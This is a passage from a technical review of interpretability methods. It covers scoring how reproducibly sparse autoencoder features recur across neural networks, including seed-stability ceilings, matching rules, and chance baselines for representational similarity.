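$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i W^{(i)}_{enc}a^{(i)}(x)+b_{enc}\Big),\qquad \hat a^{(i)}(x)=W^{(i)}_{dec}f(x)+b^{(i)}_{dec},$$

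where $a^{(i)}(x)$ is network $i$'s activation on input $x$. Each latent has a single activation and a separate decoder direction for each network, so the networks' coordinates can differ freely. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, use separate encoders instead. During training, one network's encoder produces the code, and every network's decoder has to reconstruct its own activations from it. They trained a dictionary of 6,144 entries on three image models.

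These methods find shared features partly because their training rewards sharing. *SPARC* (2025) adds up the networks' codes, selects the most active latents, and makes every network use that selection. Ognev and colleagues show that this joint selection can inflate the measured agreement between models. They trained several kinds of shared dictionary on four language models of about a billion parameters each. With joint selection, SPARC's latents correlated better across models than those of their own SharedSAE. When each model had to select latents from its own activations, SharedSAE's latents correlated better, and SPARC's reconstruction of one model, Gemma-3, fell from 0.63 to 0.25.

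About half the time during training, SharedSAE uses one randomly chosen model to select the latents for all four. Its latents correlate across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of separate SAEs matched after training. Still, of the 128 latents selected for each model per token, an average of only 59 are common to all four. Ognev and colleagues also found that the contexts that activate a latent were more consistent across models than its effects on output.

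Their measure of how many models use a latent comes close to a recurrence score. If model $m$ selects the latent on $n_m$ tokens, the effective number of models is

$$N_{eff}=\frac{\left(\sum_m n_m\right)^2}{\sum_m n_m^2}.$$

A latent that three models use 100 times each and a fourth never uses scores 3. If one model uses it 100 times and the others 10 times each, it scores 1.6. But the training objective has already pushed this score up. A fairer test is to freeze the dictionary and attach a model that had no part in building it. When Ognev and colleagues did this with each of their four models in turn, reconstruction reached 97% or 98% of what the model's own SAE achieved. However, they trained the added model's encoder partly on the latents that the other models had selected, so training still encouraged sharing somewhat. For a GERP-style score, it seems safer to train separate dictionaries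 and match them afterwards, then use shared dictionaries to check features that the matching missed.

### What counts as a gap

When a species has a gap in an alignment column, GERP++ removes that species from the column, which lowers the expected number of substitutions. An alignment distinguishes a gap from a changed base, but a matching rule shows only that no partner passed the threshold. Copying the GERP++ step literally would therefore make a network score useless, because removing every network without a match would leave only networks with one, and every feature would appear to recur perfectly.

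A missing match can have several causes. The second network may not represent the property, which is what the score is meant to detect. Its SAE may have failed to extract a feature the network has. Or the SAE may represent the feature with a different arrangement of latents, which appears to be common. Ognev and colleagues found two separate latents for the word "United" in their shared dictionary. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* distinguishes latents in a larger SAE that are new from those that are finer versions of latents in a smaller one.

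Splitting has a predictable effect on correlation. Suppose a latent in A is either on or off, and is active on a small share $p$ of tokens. Network B covers the same tokens with several latents, one of which is active on a share $q$ of all tokens. The correlation between that latent and the one in A is approximately

$$\rho\approx\sqrt{q/p}.$$

If network B splits the feature into two equal parts, each part has a correlation of about 0.71 with the original, just above a threshold of 0.7. With three equal parts, each correlation falls to 0.58 and the feature seems to be missing, although B represents all of it. An uneven split of 80% and 20% gives correlations of 0.89 and 0.45, so the larger part easily passes the threshold and the feature seems to recur.

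The reverse is merging, where one latent blends several underlying subspaces, as *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) describes. If one latent in B covers two equally common features of A, it correlates with each at about 0.71. Best match would count both features as recurring, while one-to-one assignment would leave one of them without its true partner. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues) describes a related problem called absorption, in which a general latent acquires arbitrary exceptions. For example, a latent for month names might fail to activate on "January" because another latent covers that word, which lowers its correlation with an intact month latent in another network.

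Split and merged features should not count as gaps, because the second network still represents the property. One way to avoid counting them is to match small groups of features. *Convergent Learning* included a method that predicts one neuron from a few neurons in the other network, and a clustering method that matches groups to groups. In the example of three equal parts, the sum of B's latents would correlate perfectly with the latent in A. Matching groups also makes accidental matches more likely, so the baseline would have to allow groups of the same size.

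The term gap is best kept for networks in which extraction failed. Deciding whether it failed requires evidence from outside the matching rule. One sign would be that the second network's SAE reconstructs activations unusually badly on the tokens where the feature should be active. Another would be that a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the property directly from the activations, succeeds although no latent or small group of latents matches. In that case, the network could drop out of the column, as a species with a gap does in GERP++. It should not count as a match, because a probe can also succeed when the property merely follows from other things the network represents.

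## How much disagreement comes from the extraction tool

When one SAE is trained on each network, a missing match could come from either the network or the SAE, because both differ. Training several SAEs on the same network shows how much disagreement comes from the SAE, much as sequencing one animal twice shows how many apparent differences between animals are sequencing errors. A latent's stability ceiling is the share of these repeated runs in which it reappears.

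### Repeating the extraction

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They compared the SAEs using EleutherAI's strict matching rule, which requires the encoder and decoder to agree. On one feedforward layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each had only 30% of their latents in common. On a layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each had 42% in common.

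Adding more seeds reduces the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no partner in any of the other eight, and the curve Paulo and Belrose fitted levels off above zero. Some unmatched latents look like good features. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted its activity well (0.87 out of 1). The partner assigned to it in a second SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with it and responded to single characters inside longer words. An easily described latent may therefore be missing from another SAE, even one trained on the same network.

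### A reappearance probability for each latent

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the study by Gerasimov and colleagues that trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, estimates a separate ceiling for every latent. One SAE serves as the anchor, and the other $N=95$ serve as repeats. Write $e_i^{(0)}$ for the decoder direction of latent $i$ in the anchor and $e_j^{(k)}$ for that of latent $j$ in repeat $k$. The estimated reappearance probability is

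$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j\,\cos\big(e_i^{(0)},e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In other words, $\hat p_i$ is the share of repeats that contain at least one latent pointing in nearly the same direction. This is a best-match rule, but one-to-one assignment gave almost the same set of matched latents, with an overlap of 98%.

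Latents vary widely around the average of 0.75. Many reappear in nearly every repeat, and a smaller group reappears in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their comparison of SAE types, about 52% of the latents in this setting were stable and 10% were unstable. A second tabulation for the same layer and dictionary size gives 45% and 8%, so the shares are probably accurate only to within several percentage points. With either set of figures, it would be a mistake to apply the average ceiling to every latent, because a stable latent's absence from another network is informative, whereas an unstable latent would probably be missing anyway.

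The unstable latents also matter less to GPT-2's predictions. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, so the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, choosing both at random. This more than makes up for the difference in frequency, though stable latents also tend to have larger activations. The researchers measured how much the SAE's explained variance fell, then inserted the resulting reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured how much its next-token loss rose. Removing the unstable latents had little effect on either measure, and removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more harm.

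Descriptions of the two groups also differ. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. Unstable latents typically respond to words beginning with "Tro" or "wr", and stable ones to the phrase "no longer" or to reflexive pronouns. A GERP-style score that ignored the ceiling would therefore tend to mark spelling fragments as specific to one network, even if only the SAE failed to reproduce them.

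### What raises or lowers the ceiling

The type of SAE makes a large difference. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest latent activations for each token, and BatchTopK applies the same limit across a batch of tokens. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, and the older ReLU SAE uses an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues compared these five types on the same GPT-2 layer, with 16,384 latents each.

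| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |

Among the designs with about 60 active latents, the more stable ones reconstruct the activations less accurately. A researcher could raise the ceiling on agreement by choosing the ReLU design, but the features they scored would describe the network less completely.

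Longer training helps up to a point. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell early and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising with diminishing returns. Good reconstruction does not reliably show that an SAE has trained for long enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. With 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of latents passed a strict match, compared with 29% with 50 million.

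Ghosh and colleagues also prove that such SAEs converge on the same latents as data increases, under several conditions. One is that the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its latents. If several dictionaries are tied for best, more data does not determine which one an SAE learns, which may be why the unstable share in GPT-2 never reached zero.

A ceiling measured on one set-up can be badly wrong for another. In GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6% to 47% when the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m at each of several sparsity levels. With 64 active latents per token, 64% of latents had a match in both other SAEs. With 256 active latents, 3.4% did,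 partly because 69% of the latents were never active.

The lowest figures come from *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), in which only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents matched between seeds. The study counted mutual best matches with a threshold of 0.7, and attributes the low rate to its use of TopK SAEs with dictionaries eight times as wide as the activations. Neither the matching rule nor the SAE design seems enough to explain the low rate. The GPT-2 dictionaries were even wider, at 21 times the width of the activations, and changing the matching rule for them made almost no difference. Short training is a plausible cause, given the 2% that Ghosh and colleagues found with 5 million activations.

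Most of these ceilings may also be too high. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order, which probably makes the dictionaries easier to match. Sharing the starting weights would make them easier still to match. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed. They suspect that an earlier report of matching latents in adjacent layers depended on that shared seed. A shared seed could also explain the suspiciously high decoder cosines that McCann found between Pythia seeds.

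But shared data order cannot explain all of the stability. Gerasimov and colleagues ran the same SAE training procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, and most latents were unstable across a wide range of cosine thresholds. The SAE procedure therefore does not produce stable latents from just any activations. Automatic descriptions of the untrained network's latents still often scored well, so checking descriptions alone would not have revealed the instability. Researchers can also use untrained networks as a baseline for recurrence between networks, but here the control tests the extraction tool.

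### When the subspace recurs and its latents do not

Two SAEs can capture exactly the same information without sharing a single latent. Suppose that one SAE covers a three-dimensional region of activation space with latents along the axes, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Another SAE settles on

$$\tfrac13(-1,2,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,2,-1).$$

These directions are also perpendicular to each other and span the same space, but none has a cosine above 0.67 with any axis. No latent therefore recurs at a threshold of 0.7.

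Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could cause instability by building synthetic data whose true features were known. They created 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty were "full-rank" features, free to point anywhere, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. These 20 are the rows of $UV$, where the two rows of $V$ span the plane and $U$ holds each direction's two coefficients. Each activation was the sum of eight randomly chosen directions. The researchers then trained TopK SAEs on these activations, using several random seeds.

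Latents for the 80 free directions reappeared almost every time and matched those directions almost exactly. Latents for the 20 directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and often pointed away from the true directions, though the SAEs agreed on the plane itself much more than expected by chance. Two directions are enough to describe any point in a plane, so many other sets of directions could replace the original 20, and the reconstruction loss does little to favor the original ones.

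The unstable latents of the real GPT-2 show a milder version of this pattern. The study measured how widely each group of latents spreads using effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions fills. The unstable latents filled 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, and the stable ones about 80%. To test whether the region recurs, let $X_b$ hold the unstable decoder directions of SAE $b$, and let $P_a$ project onto the $r$ main directions of the unstable latents in SAE $a$. The share that carries over is

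$$R_{a\to b}=\frac{\lVert P_aX_b\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_b\rVert_F^2}.$$

In the three-dimensional example, $R=1$. In GPT-2, the subspace from one SAE described the unstable latents of another SAE accurately.

This is weaker evidence than the plane, because a region with an effective rank of 450 to 500 is fairly large. A random $r$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space captures an average of $r/d$ of a direction's squared length, which is 59% for 450 of 768 dimensions. The activations used as input to all the SAEs also vary more in some directions than in others, which could draw their dictionaries towards the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises from a shared subspace.

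A shared subspace could also produce false matches. If many latents lie in one region, a new SAE may have one within the threshold by chance. Lim and colleagues checked this on Pythia-70m. Stable latents and their best matches were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best matches. In that setting, at least, a cosine above 0.7 usually identified the same latent. The test covered only stable latents, so it does not conflict with the subspace explanation for unstable ones.

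If groups of latents are to stand in for constrained elements, one could score a group of $r$ latents by

$$\frac{R-r/d}{1-r/d},$$

which is 0 on average for a random subspace and 1 for perfect recurrence. The groups would have to be small, since a group that spans most of the space recurs almost automatically. Activity in related contexts is one possible criterion for membership. Between networks, a fitted rotation would have to come first. Even a perfect subspace score would leave open whether the second network draws the same distinctions within that space.

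### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Cosines also don't measure when latents are active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that direction and activity can vary independently, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Two latents can point in the same direction but never be active together, or always be active together but point in perpendicular directions.

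Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested the effects directly, using the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Ablating a latent means subtracting its contribution from the activations and letting the rest of the network run. Li did this with a latent from one SAE, then separately with its match from another SAE on the same layer. If $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the resulting changes in the network's output, the error is

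$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2},$$

summed over 500 images that neither SAE had seen in training. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. Each setting had five SAEs and 2,560 matched pairs.

| Layer and dictionary size | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6, 6,144 latents | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP layer 11, 6,144 latents | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
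| DINOv2 layer 11, 3,072 latents | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but at DINOv2 layer 6 about two fifths of the pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed. Pairs are very unlikely to pass by accident. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners among trained latents, and none passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions.

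A cheaper test at the edited layer predicted nearly all the outcomes, with 23 to 34 errors per setting. It compares what the two latents add to the activations. Let $c$ be the cosine of their decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine of their activations across tokens, and $s$ the overall size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. The error at that layer is

$$1+s^2-2sc\rho.$$

The smallest possible value is $1-(c\rho)^2$, reached when $s=c\rho$. It can fall below 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. The usual threshold is therefore too lenient by this standard, because a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 cannot pass the test even if the two latents are active on exactly the same tokens.

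Li also tried replacing a latent with a weighted combination of all the latents in the second SAE, in case the second SAE had split it. In every setting, this rescued at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of pairs with a cosine of 0.7 or below. The second dictionary may still span the right directions, but no fixed combination of its latents is active in the right places. These results come from vision models and a ReLU design, so the pass rates may not carry over to language models. They do suggest that recovering a shared subspace often won't recover the feature's effect.

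### Separating the two causes

Wang and colleagues have made the closest attempt so far to separate the causes, by comparing Pythia-160M's latents with those from three other sets of SAEs. A latent's best correlation averaged 0.81 with a second set of SAEs on the same network, 0.76 with a Pythia trained from another seed, and 0.74 with Mamba. At face value, most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 between the two Pythia networks also appears between two sets of SAEs on the same network. However, the averages are not corrected for chance, even though each latent's best correlation was picked from hundreds of thousands. They also do not show which latents are missing because the networks differ.

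Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, factorised each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions, using five random starts to estimate a ceiling on recurrence. The median ceiling was 0.84, and the most widely shared dimension scored 0.54 across models, or 64% of the ceiling. The ceiling is probably too high, because the researchers chose one setting of the factorisation partly for its stable results.

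When two networks have different ceilings, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses $\sqrt{r_Ar_B}$ as the ceiling for agreement between them, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ measure how well repeated extractions agree within each network. If $r_A$ is 0.80 and $r_B$ is 0.90, the highest agreement to expect between the networks is about 0.85. Dividing the observed agreement by this ceiling gives a corrected value. A low ceiling amplifies noise in this value, and a corrected value above 1 means the assumptions have failed.

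A recurrence score needs the same correction for each latent, which requires several networks and several SAEs on each. *PolyPythias* (2025) supplies suitable networks, with ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia. One could take ten networks of one size, train ten SAEs on the reference network and five on each of the other nine, and vary both the starting weights and the order of the data. Let $s_i$ be the share of the nine repeats on the reference network that contain latent $i$, and $o_i$ the share of the 45 SAEs on other networks that do. If a share $q_i$ of the other networks has the feature, and extraction works equally well on all of them, then apart from chance matches

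$$o_i\approx q_is_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q_i\approx\frac{o_i}{s_i}.$$

Both shares must use the same matching rule. Decoder cosines would work for $s_i$ but not for $o_i$, so activation correlation is the safer choice for both.

In an invented example, two latents are each found by 30 of the 45 SAEs on other networks, so both have a raw recurrence of $30/45=0.67$. The first turns up in three or four of the five SAEs on every network, and in six of the nine repeats on the reference network. Its corrected recurrence is $0.67/0.67=1$, so every network probably has the feature and the SAEs sometimes miss it. The second turns up in all five SAEs on six networks, in none on the other three, and in all nine repeats. Its corrected recurrence is $0.67/1=0.67$, so three networks probably lack the feature.

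The 45 SAEs cover only nine other networks, and the five on each network share whatever that network learned, so they are not 45 independent tests of the networks. There are also only nine repeats, which gives an $s_i$ of 0.75 a standard error of about 0.14, compared with 0.04 for the 95 repeats on GPT-2. Training so many SAEs takes a lot of compute, and a first screen that needs less may help. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six statistics of a single SAE, ranking a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a latent lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

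Repeated extraction also gives a workable definition of a gap. If a latent has a ceiling of 0.67 and the SAEs fail independently, the chance that all five miss a feature the network has is $0.33^5$, or 0.4%, so five misses can count as a real absence. With a ceiling of 0.2, all five would miss it 33% of the time, so the network should be left out of the column.

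## Choosing a baseline for chance recurrence

A stability ceiling limits how high a feature's recurrence can go. A score also needs a lower reference point, which is the recurrence expected without the effect the researcher wants to detect. GERP uses the neutral rate, estimated from sites where mutations should not affect fitness. These sites share genomes and evolutionary history with the constrained sites, so selection is the main difference between them. Independently trained networks have no shared history, and nobody has identified a set of features that the training loss does not affect. Researchers instead build comparisons that remove one possible cause of agreement, and the choice of comparison determines what a high score means.

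### Shuffling the inputs

For the simplest baseline, the researcher runs the same text through both networks, then shuffles the order of one network's activations, so that network A's activations on "January" might be paired with network B's on "although". Each feature keeps its frequency and range of values, and any agreement that remains is accidental.

Rare latents can match well by chance. Suppose a latent is active on 3 of 30,000 tokens, and the second network has 100,000 equally rare latents. After shuffling, each of these has about a 9/30,000 chance of sharing an active token with the first latent, so about 30 of them will. One shared token out of three gives a correlation of about 0.33, so the best match will almost always reach that level, even though the average correlation is close to zero. A latent active on thousands of tokens would have a much lower chance level, so using one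 level for the whole dictionary would favour rare latents.

The shuffled comparison also has to repeat every step of the real one. If the real analysis searched 100,000 latents for the best match, each shuffle must search all 100,000.

Neighbouring tokens are not independent. A latent for French text may stay active for a whole passage, and shuffling single tokens breaks up that run, so the baseline underestimates how often long overlaps occur by chance. Shuffling whole passages keeps these runs intact. If the passages are equally long, it also keeps positions aligned, so two latents that both respond to the first token of a passage will still agree after the shuffle, and the baseline will count their agreement as chance.

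### Width, depth and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses shuffling as a general correction for similarity scores between whole layers. Huh and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2024. It says that networks converge on a common representation of reality as they become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. The main evidence was that more capable language models looked more similar to vision models.

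One common measure of that similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold two layers' activations on the same $n$ inputs, with one row per input and the average of each column subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

CKA is high when pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one layer also have a large inner product in the other. It measures global structure because every pair counts. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap focuses on local structure by finding the $k$ most similar inputs to each input in each network and computing the share that appear in both lists.

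CKA does not fall to zero for unrelated layers. If two layers contain independent noise with $d$ dimensions each, every entry of their sample cross-covariance has a small random error with an expected square of $1/(n-1)$. There are $d^2$ entries, so the errors add up to $d^2/(n-1)$. After normalisation, the chance level grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$ while $d$ is small compared with $n$. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average over random shuffles, which depends on each layer's effective dimension. For noise that varies equally in every direction, it comes to about

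$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 dimensions, two unrelated layers should score about 0.5. With eight times as many dimensions, they should score 0.89. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which lowers these scores, but a wider network can still score as more similar to everything. The nearest-neighbour overlap expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, which is just under 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

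Depth adds a second bias. Researchers often do not know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 2-layer networks give 4 comparisons, while two 128-layer networks give 16,384. With more comparisons, the highest score arising by chance tends to be higher.

To correct for both biases, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs 200 to 500 times and find a threshold $\tau$ that about 5% of chance scores exceed. If $s$ is the observed score and $s_{\max}$ the highest possible one, the calibrated score is

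$$s_{cal}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and a perfect score stays at 1. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, each shuffle applies the same new order to every layer, recomputes all the comparisons and takes their maximum. Correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum is not enough, because the largest of many corrected chance scores is still above zero. On simulated noise, the full procedure kept the false alarm rate at or below 5%.

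Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original test with 12 language models and 17 vision models, 204 pairs in all, on 1,024 captioned images. For each similarity measure, they correlated the scores with the language models' capability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an unbiased estimator | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (fewer pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
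| Nearest-neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Calibration removed much of the trend in the global measures but almost none of it in the local one. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A version of CKA that responds only to the exact distances between very close inputs showed no alignment after calibration. Different networks therefore seem to place the same inputs near each other, but not at the same distances.

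All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, so vision and language models share some global structure. The increase in similarity with capability mostly disappeared, although a correlation of 0.45 remained for ordinary CKA.

### The dispute over what converges

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues used the same calibration and reached a different conclusion. They point out that CKA is global and uses distances, while neighbour overlap is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours. Neither is a global measure that ignores distances, so they built one from minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ inputs with the smallest total length, and the new measure is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

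Tree overlap increased with model capability much as neighbour overlap did, and across the 204 pairs the two were almost perfectly rank-correlated (0.968). You and colleagues then required the networks to agree on distances too. They multiplied each shared link or neighbour by

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{t}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the rescaled distances in the two networks and $t$ sets the tolerance. At $t=0.1$, a 10% difference in distance reduces the weight to 0.39. At that setting, the local measure kept 39% of its unweighted value and the global one 35%, and both trends weakened as the requirement became stricter. On this account, networks converge on which inputs are related, at both scales, and much less on the distances.

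In October, Shi and colleagues showed that tree overlap reflects global structure less than it appears to. When all distances differ, a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the shared links in the pairs they studied. The remaining links also overlapped more than expected by chance in nearly all pairs, but the study did not establish a trend with model size. Tree overlap therefore mostly repeats the local result, and the evidence that global structure converges is weaker than You and colleagues suggest.

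Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration removes the CKA trend. When the score is a maximum over layers, the layers with the highest chance level determine the threshold, and these may not be the layers that produced the observed maximum. If that chance level rises quickly with model size, calibration can reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, it changed the rank correlation from 0.68 to −0.85, though with only three model sizes. When they fixed the layers in advance and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families tested. A different normalisation reversed the trend in one of those families, so global convergence remains an open question. Contrary to the table above, they found that calibration barely changed the trend of unbiased CKA. They measured trends within model families instead of across all of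 them, which may explain the difference.

Even the local result depends on how many inputs the researcher uses. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared the image model DINOv2 with a language model and found that their ten nearest neighbours had an overlap of 0.135 among 1,024 samples. With 15 million samples, the overlap fell to 0.008. In a large collection the ten nearest neighbours are very close, so two models must agree about fine detail to share them. The lower figure is still about 12,000 times the chance level of 10 in 15 million. (Koepke and colleagues give a ratio of about 800, apparently from the chance level for one million samples.) But they argue that the ratio is irrelevant, because identical representations would overlap completely at any scale. GERP subtracts the chance level instead of dividing by it, which would leave the score at about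 0.008.

Most of this dispute concerns networks with different designs and data. The evidence of fine-grained agreement is better for networks that differ only in their seed. Shi and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia-410M models while increasing the number of samples from 256 to 16,384, and the overlap at a fixed number of neighbours stayed almost constant.

None of these measures scores individual features, but the same biases would affect a score that did. A feature's best match improves with the size of the other dictionary and the number of layers searched, so a recurrence score that isn't corrected for this would rise with model size even if the features were no more reproducible. Choosing the layers in advance would avoid the problem that Shi and colleagues found.

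A feature can beat the shuffled baseline simply because both networks receive the same inputs, so shuffling does not test whether the networks learned anything. In real text and images, some inputs are much more alike than others. A random network roughly preserves these similarities, so two untrained networks should agree about them, and shuffling destroys that agreement. Consistent with this, Kapoor and colleagues found high alignment between the first layers of untrained convolutional networks. In one of Gröger and colleagues' simulations, calibrated CKA stayed at zero for unrelated random networks given the same inputs, but those inputs were Gaussian noise, which lacks the similarity structure of real data.

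### Rotating the other network's layer

A random rotation leaves the inputs in order but replaces each neuron with a random combination of all the neurons in the layer. It preserves the distances between inputs and everything a linear classifier could read from the layer. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* uses this baseline to compute excess correlation. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5, a cut-off that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge is arbitrary.

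The rotation in that work is approximate. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, which follows the same procedure, describes the rotation as multiplying the activations by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers. Such a matrix also stretches the space, but this should hardly matter, because correlation ignores scale and each mixed neuron still points in a random direction.

A positive excess means that individual neurons match across the networks, not merely the space that the neurons span. Other experiments have found such matches. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) rotated image networks and found that ResNet20 networks trained from different seeds matched best in their original axes, with the match declining gradually as the rotation increased. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, including two copies of Pythia-160M with different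 seeds. In essentially every comparison, the original axes matched better than randomly rotated ones but worse than the best possible alignment. Kapoor and colleagues found less agreement in vision transformers, where rotation made no detectable difference.

For recurrence, the rotation baseline is often too strict, because a shared direction scores no better than chance unless it lies near a neuron's axis. For example, if two networks both represent French text as a direction spread evenly over 100 neurons, no single neuron in either network tracks French well. The best correlation is then low both before and after rotation, so the excess is near zero even though both networks have the feature.

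A baseline of random mixtures could be too lenient for SAE latents. A random mixture of thousands of latents is active on almost every input and resembles no sparse latent, so even a mediocre match would score higher than the baseline. On small samples, this baseline also misses accidental overlaps between rare features, which only shuffling the inputs would reveal.

### Untrained networks

To find out what training the networks adds, a researcher can repeat the analysis on networks that each have their own random weights, training SAEs and matching latents exactly as before. Any recurrence across these networks must come from the inputs, the architecture or the method.

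There is good reason to expect some. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, suggest that the inputs may already be sparse mixtures of features. Write an input as $x=Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of many features, few of them active at once, and $D$ holds their directions. If untrained networks A and B begin by multiplying by random matrices $W_A$ and $W_B$, their activations are

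$$W_ADz\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_BDz.$$

The directions differ between the two networks, but $z$ is the same. If SAEs can recover $z$ from each network, their latents will be active on the same inputs and correlate strongly, even though neither network has learned anything. Later layers are nonlinear, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random nonlinear networks preserved this sparse structure and sometimes appeared to strengthen it.

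Their main experiment tested whether common measures of SAE quality depend on the language model having been trained. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions. One version was the model at its starting weights. Others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and some of these kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input). For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were ones that activated the latent.

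The scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, and the scores fell almost to chance. An understandable latent is therefore weak evidence that the network learned a feature, at least for these SAEs.

The latents did differ in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if latents came to represent more abstract properties. In randomised models most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual average scores do not show that SAEs find anything beyond what random networks contain, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more.

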